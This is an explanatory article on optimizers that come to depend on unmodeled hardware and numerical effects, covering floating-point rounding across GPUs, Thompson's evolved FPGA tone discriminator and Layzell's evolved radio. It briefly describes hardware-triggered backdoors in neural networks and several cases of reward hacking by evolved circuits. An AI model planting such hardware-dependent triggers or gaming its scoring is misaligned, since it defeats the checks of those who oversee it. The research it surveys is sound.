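# Trained systems that exploit unmodeled properties of their own hardware or numerics

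## What a program's description leaves out about the machine that runs it

Engineers design and program computers using simplified descriptions, in which a logic gate outputs 0 or 1, an addition returns the exact sum of two numbers, and a program gives the same result whether it runs quickly or slowly. In the physical machine, wires carry voltages that can take any value in a range, arithmetic rounds its results, and parts heat up, take time to respond and give off radio waves. An *unmodeled property* is a real effect of this kind that the designers' description leaves out. It belongs to the *platform*, the hardware and low-level software on which a model runs, including the chip, the compiler and the numerical libraries.

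The omissions rarely matter to a human programmer, who works from the description. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for designs or settings with a high score. If that score comes from a real machine, it reflects how the machine actually behaves, including effects the description leaves out. Since the 1990s researchers have reported circuits, neural networks and training runs that came to depend on such effects. The best-known early case is an electronic circuit that evolved on a single chip in 1996. In 2026 researchers deliberately altered neural networks to behave differently on different processors.

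### Gates as zeros and ones

A wire holds a voltage, not a 0 or a 1. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a lecture from an undergraduate course on computer hardware, explains why a circuit that uses the voltage directly accumulates errors as it grows. A component meant to copy an input of V volts outputs V + ε instead, because of small manufacturing variations and changes in its surroundings. Since V + ε is also a legitimate voltage, later components can't separate the error from the signal.

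Designers solve this by choosing two voltage thresholds and treating any voltage below the lower one as 0 and any voltage above the higher one as 1. The range between them is called the forbidden zone, and designers specify no behavior for it. They hold outputs to tighter limits than inputs, so that a little electrical noise on the wire does not push a valid 0 into the forbidden zone. They also specify the longest each component can take to produce a correct, stable output once its inputs are stable. Circuits of this basic kind may not contain loops. If every component meets these rules, the whole circuit does too, and its designer can ignore voltages.

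These rules are design conventions, not laws of physics. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) makes the same point about the global clock, a shared signal that keeps all the parts of a circuit in step. Human designers use a clock because it makes the circuit easy to analyze, but an evolutionary search doesn't need that. A circuit with no clock, many loops and some voltages in the forbidden zone still does something. Its behavior may depend on the temperature of the room or on which individual chip it runs on, because it doesn't follow the convention that normally keeps those differences from affecting the result.

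### Arithmetic that rounds

Computers do most scientific and neural-network arithmetic with *floating-point numbers*. Each has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, so the machine must round most results before storing them. Goldberg noted in the standard tutorial, *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (1991), that almost every programming language has a floating-point type.

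For example, a decimal format with three significant digits stores 1230 as 1.23 × 10³ and 23.4 as 2.34 × 10¹. Their exact sum is 1253.4, which needs five digits, so the machine keeps 1250 and drops the remaining 3.4. Single and double precision use binary and keep more digits, equivalent to about 7 and 16 decimal digits.

The order of additions therefore matters. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰. Neighboring double-precision numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰, and subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0. If the sum is instead grouped as 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰), the bracket is exactly 0 and the result is 0.1. Rounded addition is called *non-associative* because (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

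Adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the result, even when the numbers don't differ enormously in size. *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding 0.5, 512 and 512.5 in half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits. Starting from the left gives 512.5 + 512.5 = 1025, with no rounding. Starting from the right gives 512 + 512.5 = 1024.5, which rounds to 1024 because half-precision numbers just above 1024 are a whole unit apart. Adding the remaining 0.5 gives 1024.5 again, which again rounds to 1024.

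When a program adds a and b, the machine generally returns (a + b)(1 + δ), where δ is the small relative error from rounding the exact sum to the nearest number the format can hold. This error varies with the operands, and regrouping a long sum changes the operands at every step, so it can change the total. Thinking Machines shuffled a list of four numbers and their negatives 10,000 times and added them up after each shuffle. The exact total is always zero, but the shuffles produced 102 different totals.

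None of this is random. The same additions in the same order, under the same rounding rules, give the same error every time.

### Why two chips add in different orders

Two computations are *bitwise identical* if their results match in every stored digit. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) give a small example in which two chips produce results that are not bitwise identical. The example adds up the squares of all the entries in a 100-by-100 matrix with 0.01 in every cell. There are 10,000 squares of 0.0001 each, so the answer is 1. They computed the sum by matrix multiplication on two NVIDIA graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that runs most neural networks.

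| | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 1 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.9999999403953552 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 0.9999990463256836 |

In single precision, the A100's result is the first representable number below 1, and the H100's is sixteen representable numbers below 1. Some shortfall exists before any addition because 0.01 has no exact binary form. Both chips start from the same matrix, so the difference between their results comes from how they group the sums.

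The grouping depends on the *kernel*, a small program that carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a GPU or similar chip. A numerical library contains many kernels for the same operation. To add 100 numbers, one kernel might add them in order, while another gives 20 numbers to each of five processor cores and then combines the five subtotals. The two methods are mathematically equivalent. Their speed depends on hardware features such as the number of cores and the size of the fast memory, so library developers tune the choice of kernel to each chip. The A100 and the H100 have different hardware resources, so the library selected a different kernel for each, and the two kernels grouped the intermediate results differently.

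Modern GPUs contain special units for multiplying matrices. The hardware beneath the kernel fixes how a single instruction on these units adds its terms, and software cannot change this. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) found by testing that for 16-bit inputs, the A100's unit adds 8 products at once and the H100's adds 16. For most low-precision formats, the units do not follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Compliance would require extra circuitry for rounding at every step, which may not be worthwhile for neural networks because they tend to tolerate rounding errors.

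Manufacturers seldom document these details, but anyone with access to the chip can recover many of them from its outputs. Xie and colleagues fill a list with ones, then replace two entries with an enormous number M and its negative. Rounding erases every 1 that is added to M or −M before the two cancel, so the total is the number of ones added afterwards. By moving M and −M around the list, the researchers can reconstruct the whole order of addition. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts every bit of a language model's intermediate results on several types of NVIDIA GPU. The rounding errors are also the same from one copy of a chip to the next, unlike effects below the digital convention, which can vary between two chips of the same make. Cankaya ran a model on A100 cards from two cloud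 providers and got identical bits.

The order of additions can also change on a single chip, depending on the *batch size*, the number of inputs the chip processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself, but with a small one this would leave some cores idle. A kernel may therefore split each sum among several cores, which regroups the additions. As a result, the same input can produce slightly different numbers depending on the batch size, which is one reason language models can give users different answers to the same prompt.

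Describing a program as a rule that maps inputs to outputs also leaves out how long each step takes. Timing can change the result in some kernels, because each core adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition then depends on which core finishes first, which depends on the state of the chip's memory, its clock frequency and even its temperature. Such kernels are the exception. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got bit-for-bit identical results, and found that a language model normally produces its output without using any of these kernels. Cankaya found them only in certain models with weights compressed to integers.

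PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), a page in the manual of a widely used library for neural networks, says that bitwise identical results are not guaranteed across platforms or releases, or between batched and unbatched computation. NVIDIA gives a similar warning about its linear-algebra routines on GPUs of different architectures. For simple sums, NVIDIA offers a setting that gives identical results on different GPUs but takes 20 to 30 percent longer on large problems. Adding numbers in the same order is not enough to get identical results on chips from different manufacturers, because the chips also round differently. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, avoided this problem by computing the sums exactly and rounding once at the end. They trained a language model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips and got bitwise identical results.

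### How a search finds what its designers left out

Unlike a designer, who can deliberately use only known effects, an optimizer can use an effect without any knowledge of it because it selects whatever scores well.

A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of candidate designs, each written as a string of symbols. It scores every candidate, gives the better ones more offspring, and mixes parents and makes small random changes to produce the next generation. *Gradient descent*, the usual way to train a neural network, calculates how a slight change in each of the network's numerical settings would change its error, then adjusts all the settings slightly to reduce the error. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that preceded a high reward.

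Suppose the designers' description predicts a score D(x) for a candidate x. On a real platform h the measured score is

S(x, h) = D(x) + E(x, h),

where E stands for everything the description omits. The search compares values of S. A gain in E counts for exactly as much as an equal gain in D, and no step of the procedure separates them. Even a tiny gain can be decisive. Thompson and colleagues recommend basing selection on a candidate's rank in the population, so that the best candidate can expect the same number of offspring whether it leads by a wide margin or a narrow one.

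Selection can act on an unmodeled effect that differs between candidates and repeats from trial to trial. Rounding errors on a fixed platform meet both conditions. An effect that is the same for all candidates favors none of them, and one that fluctuates at random between trials mostly acts as noise.

The effect must also be present while the scoring takes place. In Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, each score was a measurement of a circuit on a real reconfigurable chip, which put the physics of that chip within reach of the search. Had the scores come from a simulator that treats gates as 0 or 1, the search could not have selected for anything else about the chip. (It could still have selected for quirks of the simulator, which is itself a program on some platform.)

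A search that uses only scores, such as a genetic algorithm, can exploit deviations between chips more directly than gradient descent can. Gradient descent normally derives its directions from the network's formulas, which treat arithmetic as exact. Möller and colleagues point out that the deviations are not differentiable, because they jump from one value to another instead of changing smoothly, so there is no slope to follow. Rounding still affects the numbers that go into each update.

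A system that exploits an unmodeled property is not necessarily *reward hacking*, which means raising a measured score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. A circuit may do its task well by means its designers never considered, but it may then fail when somebody moves it to another chip.

### Found, accidental or planted

A system's behavior can come to depend on its hardware in several ways. An optimizer may have found a hardware effect because candidates that used it scored higher. The dependence may have arisen by accident, as in the matrix example, where nothing selected for the discrepancy or benefited from it. Or an attacker may have planted it. An attacker may well use an optimizer too, but to produce different behavior on different hardware, whereas in the first case the optimizer was selecting only for good performance and the hardware effect was a means to that.

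Strictly, an effect counts as exploitation by a trained system only if an optimizer found it in this sense. Accidental effects still matter because an optimizer can select only from effects that exist, and accidents show which ones do, how large they are and how reliably they recur. Anyone who alleges exploitation also has to rule out an accident. In an unaltered model, small numerical deviations rarely change a prediction, and the inputs they affect are random.

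Planted behavior is evidence of what a model can contain. If an attacker can set a network's weights so that a difference in the last few digits changes its decision, then such weights exist, and a search could in principle find them. This doesn't establish how likely ordinary training is to find them, since ordinary training has no objective that rewards disagreement between chips. If a model gives one answer on an A100 and another on an H100, an observer can't tell from that behavior alone which of the three histories it has. The observer would also need to know how the model was produced and what its training rewarded.

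## An evolved circuit that depended on one particular chip

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit directly on a chip. The algorithm scored each candidate circuit only on how well it told two tones apart.

### A timing task without a clock

The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, was a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections an engineer can change by loading a string of bits. It had 4,096 cells, and Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of them. Each cell could compute a simple logical function of the signals from its four neighbors. In each direction it sent out either that result or a signal relayed unchanged from another neighbor.

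Eighteen bits configured each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ such strings, or about 10⁵⁴². None could damage the chip, because its internal connections run in only one direction and cannot join two outputs. Thompson could therefore let the algorithm load any string without first checking that it made a sensible circuit.

The input was a square wave, a voltage that alternates between low and high, with a frequency of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output was supposed to hold at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time each cycle, or a resistor and capacitor outside the chip to filter the signal, would have made this easy, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, so crossing all hundred cells in turn would take less than half a microsecond. The 10 kHz wave stays at each level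 for 50 microseconds, and the 1 kHz wave for 500. Under the digital description, the circuit could respond over times that long only by using loops, in which cells feed signals back to one another. According to Thompson, many people thought it couldn't be done.

### How the algorithm scored a circuit

The search began with 50 random strings. The best string in each generation passed unchanged into the next, and the algorithm bred the other 49 from parents picked by rank, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes per string.

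To score a string, the equipment reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second tones into the input, five at each frequency, in random order. An integrator, an analog device that adds up a voltage over time, measured the output during each tone. The score was

(1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |,

so a circuit did well if its average output voltage differed greatly between the two frequencies.

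Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ to correct for the integrator, which read the two frequencies slightly differently, by about 0.7 percent judging from the constants. A circuit that copies its input to its output is high half the time at either frequency, so it should score zero. Without the correction, copying circuits received a small score and the population stopped improving beyond them. These circuits exploited an unmodeled property of the measuring equipment, not of the chip. This was also reward hacking, because they scored without making progress on the task.

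Earlier experiments had failed because they scored the output only as above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, which gave no credit for very small improvements.

The run took two to three weeks. Testing took about two weeks of that, because 50 circuits over 5,000 generations required 250,000 evaluations of five seconds each.

### Gates that were not doing logic

An oscilloscope on the output pin showed what the best circuit of each generation was doing.

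| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high half of the wave |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still roughly a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz, unsteady for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with very irregular waveforms |
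| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct for both, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct for both, with no spikes |

The best circuit at the start could not do the task and scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise. Between generations 1,400 and 2,800, the output for the 1 kHz tone switched from high to low. This did not affect the score, which ignores the sign. There was no visible change in the thousand generations after the last spikes disappeared, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

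The ripple at generation 220 already could not be described as a series of 0s and 1s, because it was faster than the chip's gates can switch between them. The output instead wavered slightly below the normal high voltage. By generation 2,550 the waveforms would have looked "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Thompson explains that the gates were "not being used to 'do' logic". A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies very strongly, so its output usually reaches the full voltage for 0 or for 1. The evolved circuit had no clock and many loops, so nothing gave its gates time to settle at either voltage. They could act as amplifiers with continuously varying voltages, and the algorithm kept any of their behavior that raised the score.

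The population's scores began to rise only after it had become genetically uniform, the point at which useful search should end according to the usual theory of genetic algorithms. Gordon and Bentley report in their review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*, that the uniform population kept drifting through mutations that left the score unchanged until it reached strings from which it could improve. Thompson attributed much of this to an unusually high mutation rate. Such drift lets a search find an obscure physical effect even when no series of steady improvements leads to it.

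### Cells with no wired path to the output

To find out which parts of the final circuit mattered, Thompson first traced every path through the wires and cells that could end at the output. Only about half of the hundred cells were on such a path. He then tested the cells by *clamping* them, or holding their outputs at a fixed 0 or 1. A program clamped a randomly chosen cell and measured the score again, for longer than during the evolution. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the cell clamped. It repeated this with other cells to build up the largest set that the circuit could do without.

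The measurement missed some cells in the top-left corner because clamping any one of them did too little harm to detect. Clamping all of them together was noticeably harmful. Thompson checked these cells by eye, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

The circuit turned out to need 32 cells. Some of the cells it needed had no connected path to the output. Clamping one of them in the top-left corner caused stray pulses, or a short delay before the output changed. Clamping one in the bottom-right corner severely degraded the circuit, although none of its neighbors took its result as an input. (Two working signals did pass through that cell on their way elsewhere.)

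These cells had to affect the rest of the circuit by some route other than the normal wiring, probably a very local one. Thompson suggested two possibilities without testing them. The cells share power-supply wiring, so activity in one may disturb the voltage that reaches another. The coupling may instead be electromagnetic, with a changing signal in one conductor inducing a voltage in a nearby one.

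The paper counts 32 working cells, and its text does not give the number that had no wired path. A popular online version of the story has 37 working cells, five of them unconnected, and sometimes gives magnetic flux as the explanation. The electromagnetic explanation was one of two guesses.

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell then analyzed the circuit for months and, according to Gordon and Bentley, called its workings "bizarre". They found that it responds to the length of each high pulse in the input and settles on an answer within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. They could detect no activity during the pulse. The loops fell into fixed states within about 20 nanoseconds of the pulse's start and power consumption dropped to its resting level, yet the circuit still held some trace of the pulse's length when the pulse ended.

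Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips ever reproduced this. The earliest ancestor in the evolutionary record that responded to frequency at all had the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor, which did not respond. The mutations between them had changed only details such as where a cell took an unused input from. The digital description therefore cannot express the difference between a circuit that could do part of the task and one that couldn't.

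They guessed that some stray capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they could not confirm this, and the effect that measures the pulse remains unidentified. The unwired cells all sat on or beside the paths of signals whose delays were critical, and changing those delays in simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. The cells therefore probably fine-tune the timing.

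### What happened when the temperature changed

During the evolution, the chip's case temperature stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C. At that temperature, the final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for every frequency Thompson tried above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for every frequency below 1.6 kHz, so it classified both test tones with a comfortable margin. For frequencies in between, the output pulsed between the two voltages.

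Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. The changeover frequency rose and fell with the temperature. For a small fraction of the time, the output dropped to 0 volts for the 10 kHz tone at 43.0 °C and jumped to 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone at 23.5 °C. The circuit could measure time only by the behavior of its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays all vary with temperature.

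Both temperatures lie outside the roughly ten-degree range in which the circuit evolved. The circuit worked perfectly within that range, and Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect it to work outside it. Behavior at 43 °C had never affected any candidate's fitness.

### Moving the circuit

Two chips of the same make differ slightly in their delays and capacitances, and Thompson suspected that the circuit had come to rely on those of the chip it evolved on. In the 1996 paper he tested this by moving the final population to a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The score of the previously best circuit fell by about 7 percent. But another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new region, and after 100 further generations the population had a perfect circuit again. When Thompson moved this population back to the original region, its best circuit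 got worse, but another member worked perfectly there.

The final circuit also performed worse on a different XC6216, and Gordon and Bentley describe the design as not portable. The 1996 results show that this dependence on particular silicon had limits. A population of close relatives contained circuits suited to either region, which suggests that they all worked in much the same way but differed in how well their timing matched the silicon. Although a single configuration was tied to one region, the search adapted to another in about a fiftieth of its original length.

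*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), a paper from Bell Labs, reports a similar dependence in circuits that evolved on FPGAs to oscillate at a chosen frequency. Their frequencies were sensitive to temperature and to the particular piece of silicon. The circuits also exploited the scoring by running at a multiple of the target frequency, which the measurement registered as the target.

### Evolving circuits on several chips at once

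At the end of the 1996 paper, Thompson proposed removing the dependence by scoring every candidate on about ten chips from separate production batches, each at a different temperature, while also varying the supply voltage. The search would take no longer because the chips could run in parallel. He thought evolution might produce a general circuit more easily than a specialized one, but he was not certain the plan would succeed.

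Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999), in *Explorations in Design Space*, present a strategy for evolving robustness tailored to the task, the circuit and the medium. The usual digital design rules make a circuit robust by forbidding much of what silicon can do. The new strategy does not restrict the design, but requires the circuit to work in the conditions in which it will be used.

Thompson first tried this on the tone discriminator. Gordon and Bentley list the conditions he considered: temperature, power supply, variations in manufacture, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. He took the final population of the earlier experiment and evolved it further on five FPGAs kept at the limits of these conditions. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases. Since the starting population had evolved without a clock, this is some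 evidence that even circuits evolved that way can become less dependent on specific hardware.

Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, repeated the task with robustness as the main aim. The one important change to the resources was the addition of a 6 MHz clock signal, which the circuit could use or ignore. Silva and Floriano's lecture slides on the experiment, *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design* (2009), describe the procedure. The search kept a single circuit instead of a population. At each step it made three random changes, tested the result on four FPGAs at once, and undid the changes if the score had fallen. Evolution also determined which cells followed the clock.

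A circuit's score on one chip again depended on the difference between its average outputs for the two tones, less a penalty if the output switched back and forth too often during a tone. Its overall score was the lowest of its four scores. If S(x, h) = D(x) + E(x, h) is the score of circuit x on chip h, as before, the search was now maximizing

min [ S(x, h₁), S(x, h₂), S(x, h₃), S(x, h₄) ].

Because a circuit's score is now its result on the worst of the four chips, an effect that helps on only one chip no longer raises the score. An effect common to all four can still raise it, so a circuit that scores well on four chips of one make may not work as well on another make.

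According to Silva and Floriano, the resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and tolerated changes in temperature. It used the clock. Gordon and Bentley add that a digital simulation behaved exactly like the real circuit, which had never happened with the 1996 circuit. The search could have used analog effects, but it produced a circuit that the digital description covers.

The slides also say that nobody can explain exactly why this circuit works. If so, the difficulty is different from the one in 1996. The simulation does not model stray capacitance or electromagnetic coupling and still gives the right output, so whatever is hard to follow must be in the logic. The simulated waveforms contained many brief transient signals, which human designers normally avoid. Thompson hypothesized that evolution can find circuits that are properly digital, and so robust, but that lie outside the part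 of the digital design space that people explore.

The main concession made for robustness was to give the circuit a clock. Thompson had said in 1996 that a clock would make the task trivially easy, and the first circuit was notable for working without one. At 6 MHz, half a cycle of the input lasts 300 clock ticks for the 10 kHz tone and 3,000 for the 1 kHz tone, so a circuit that uses the clock doesn't have to get its timing from the physics of the chip.

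The method also needs several chips, while the original needed one. Because it added the clock and the four-chip test at the same time, the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the robustness.

Scoring circuits in more than one setting also helps with simulators, which leave out some of the limits of real hardware. Gordon and Bentley report that John Koza's group evolved many analog circuits in simulation that they could not build, for example because simulators often allow extremely high currents. Adrian Stoica and colleagues found the opposite problem, that circuits that worked on the chip sometimes failed in simulation. They then tested some candidates of each generation on hardware and others in software, which favors circuits that work in both.

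### What became of the research

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, which included the XC6216, shortly after these experiments. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, blame this for the long interruption in this research that followed. Xilinx had published what every configuration bit of the XC6200 did, whereas manufacturers of later FPGAs kept this secret and encrypted the bit strings. Other researchers have pointed to slow evaluations and the difficulty of evolving anything large. Gordon and Bentley provide some support for this view, mentioning that even a circuit for multiplying two three-bit numbers was hard to evolve.

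The work became possible again after outsiders reverse-engineered the configuration format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley and colleagues first loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four of these chips, and it ran at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of almost 6 percent. They then evolved an oscillator that used no clock on one chip and moved it to three others of the same model. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz, on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and the circuit behaved normally again when the chip cooled.

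This is a more drastic failure than Thompson's 7 percent, but the circuit was less stable to begin with, as its frequency varied by as much as 100 Hz even on its own chip. The experiment confirms that a search on current hardware can still produce circuits tied to a single chip.

Some researchers have used the adaptability instead. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Stoica simulated a logic gate that had evolved to work at 27 °C. It deteriorated at 180 °C, but further evolution at that temperature restored most of its function, Tech Briefs reported. Others have replaced the chip with materials not designed as circuits. New Electronics' *Programmable matter could make evolutionary hardware a reality* describes work with liquid crystals and carbon nanotubes, and I-Connect007 reports that a group at the University of Twente evolved computations in networks of gold nanoparticles in less than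 an hour.

Layzell looked for a way to see what an evolved circuit is doing. In *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, Layzell (1998) points out that test equipment can reach only a small region of an FPGA and that researchers cannot choose its basic components. He developed a test platform for evolving circuits, and an oscillator evolved on this board later turned out to be a radio receiver.

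## An evolved oscillator that turned out to be a radio receiver

Layzell used his test board, the evolvable motherboard, to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regularly repeating signal. Bird and Layzell (2002) report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that half of the runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well by amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory.

### The board and the score

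The board has about 1,500 electronic switches in a triangular grid, and a computer can set them all in less than a millisecond. Components plug into the grid, and the switches determine how they connect. This experiment used ten transistors. A closed switch behaves like a small resistor, but it also has a little capacitance and inductance, so the wiring could affect a circuit's behavior.

Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Low frequencies need large capacitors, which are difficult to make on a chip, so Layzell wanted a precise 25 kHz oscillator that used none. A loop of logic gates will often oscillate with little tuning, but a network of transistors oscillates only at precise voltages and currents, which random wiring is extremely unlikely to produce. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation in preliminary runs, the search had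 no partial successes to select. He therefore rewarded any output signal, even noise.

After setting the switches, the equipment waited 5 milliseconds and then took 20 readings over 2 milliseconds. The score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the average amplitude, f the average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, and k a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last factor is largest when the frequency is on target. For any frequency of 60 Hz or less, the score was simply a. This cutoff prevented hum from the British mains supply, at 50 Hz, from counting as oscillation, so Layzell had anticipated one signal from the surroundings and excluded it.

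Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of 25 kHz, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell had difficulty finding out how these circuits worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. They also simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real ones, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. They suspected that the switches were involved, which a probe can test only from the outside.

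### How the radio signal came to light

An oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits produced signals of only 10 to 50 millivolts, too weak to count as successes, and that their frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and that the signals were steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The measurement covered only 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and the score did not penalize later fluctuations.

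The frequency meter responded to any signal above 10 millivolts and gave a reading of 3 volts at the target frequency. If k in the formula is the meter's conversion constant, as the notation suggests, the frequency part of the score was worth up to 3 volts, so a faint signal close to the target could score almost as well as a strong one.

To pick up radio waves, a circuit needs an antenna and a very high input impedance, so that its input draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the board served as the antenna. They led to an open switch, which is normally treated as a break in the circuit. The real switch had an impedance of at least 100 million ohms, so a tiny voltage on the tracks could still influence the transistors. Bird and Layzell confirmed the high impedance by testing how the circuits responded to a nearby hand. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage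 rose and stayed high while the hand was there, then fell if the person was grounded. Graham-Rowe (2002), in *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, adds that exhaustive testing identified one long track as the antenna. Bird guessed that a single mutation had made reception possible.

The hand test shows that the circuits were sensitive to nearby electric fields, but not where the radio signal came from. The paper does not describe a test with the PCs switched off or give the number of radio circuits, and it introduces the explanation with "It seems". The explanation is plausible, and the weak, unsteady signals support it, but the published evidence is limited for such a well-known story.

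Later accounts differ from the original paper in some details. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, says that the circuit got a near-perfect score and that the researchers left out capacitors to force an unusual solution. The original paper says only that the scores were high, and that capacitors were avoided because of their cost on a chip. An editing error in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) made it sound as though the researchers had built the radio themselves, and the journal published a correction.

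The radio circuits exploited an unmodeled property, but they were also a case of reward hacking. Layzell wanted circuits that generated a signal, and these passed on one from elsewhere. The tone discriminator, by contrast, did the task it was scored on.

### An oscilloscope, a soldering iron and the order of the switches

Layzell had already seen circuits on this board depend on things that were not supposed to be part of them. In 1998 he evolved a NOT gate, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, using two transistors. Current in such a circuit needs a path back to the 0-volt side of the power supply, but the best circuit had no connection to the 0-volt line. Its current returned through the oscilloscope he was using to observe it, and the circuit stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope.

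The circuit scored almost the same with other transistors, so this dependence did not involve quirks of individual components. Bird and Layzell report that the circuit also worked in simulation once the simulation included a resistor to represent the oscilloscope, which confirms the explanation.

In another run, Layzell started the search from a poor NOT gate he had designed. Its score tripled in 470 generations, although it still used the same single transistor. Most of the improvement came from the switches, which were there to make connections but also had resistance. Connecting several in parallel lowers the total resistance, and the evolved circuit used every spare path on that part of the board to connect the transistor to the 0-volt line.

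Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good laboratory power supplies and extensive filtering. They were apparently sensitive to tiny disturbances in the supply voltage. After the computer reloaded it onto the board, the circuit worked whether the iron was on or off. But it failed to start if the computer set the switches in a different order from the original. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only one sequence produced. A list of open and closed switches therefore did not fully describe the circuit, because the order in which they were set also mattered.

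Other laboratories saw similar effects. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn of NASA's Ames Research Center recalls experiments in which researchers accidentally powered a circuit through a faulty wire. Repairing the wire often ruined many of the most promising circuits.

### A sensor that nobody supplied

The tone discriminator measured time using the physics of its own chip, but its only signal came through the input that Thompson had given it. The radio circuits used a signal from outside the board, which reached them through a route nobody had designed as an input. Bird and Layzell therefore call the radio a novel sensor, one that responds to something in the environment that the system had not used before. They compare it to the small bones of the mammalian middle ear, which evolved from jaw bones that had earlier supported gills.

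Cariani (1998) explains why it matters whether a machine can build its own sensors. An ordinary learning machine changes how it responds to readings from a fixed set of sensors. If those readings lack information that a task requires, further computation can't supply it, and a designer has to add another sensor. A machine that can add one itself has some *epistemic autonomy*, meaning that it partly determines what it can find out about the world. Bird and colleagues compare ordinary learning to forming new words from a fixed alphabet, and building a sensor to adding a letter.

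The radio fits this account only partly. The circuits amplified the radio waves and sent them to the output, but did not use them to distinguish one situation from another or to choose a response. The experiment is evidence that a search can create an input that nobody planned, but not that a circuit can obtain useful information through such an input.

According to Bird and Layzell, only one earlier device had constructed a sensor in a comparable way. In the 1950s the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask placed platinum electrodes in a dish of iron sulfate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. Pask rewarded the behavior he wanted by supplying more current, which let the threads grow further. Vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and chemical changes affected the threads' growth, so any of these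 could become an input. In about half a day, Pask trained one dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, and he called it an ear. He also grew systems that responded to magnetism and to acidity.

The ear took more steps than the radio because it had to respond differently to two sounds. But the evidence for it is weaker. In *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, Bird and Di Paolo (2008) say that the experimental details are unclear and that they know of no independent replication.

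### Whether a simulation could have produced the radio

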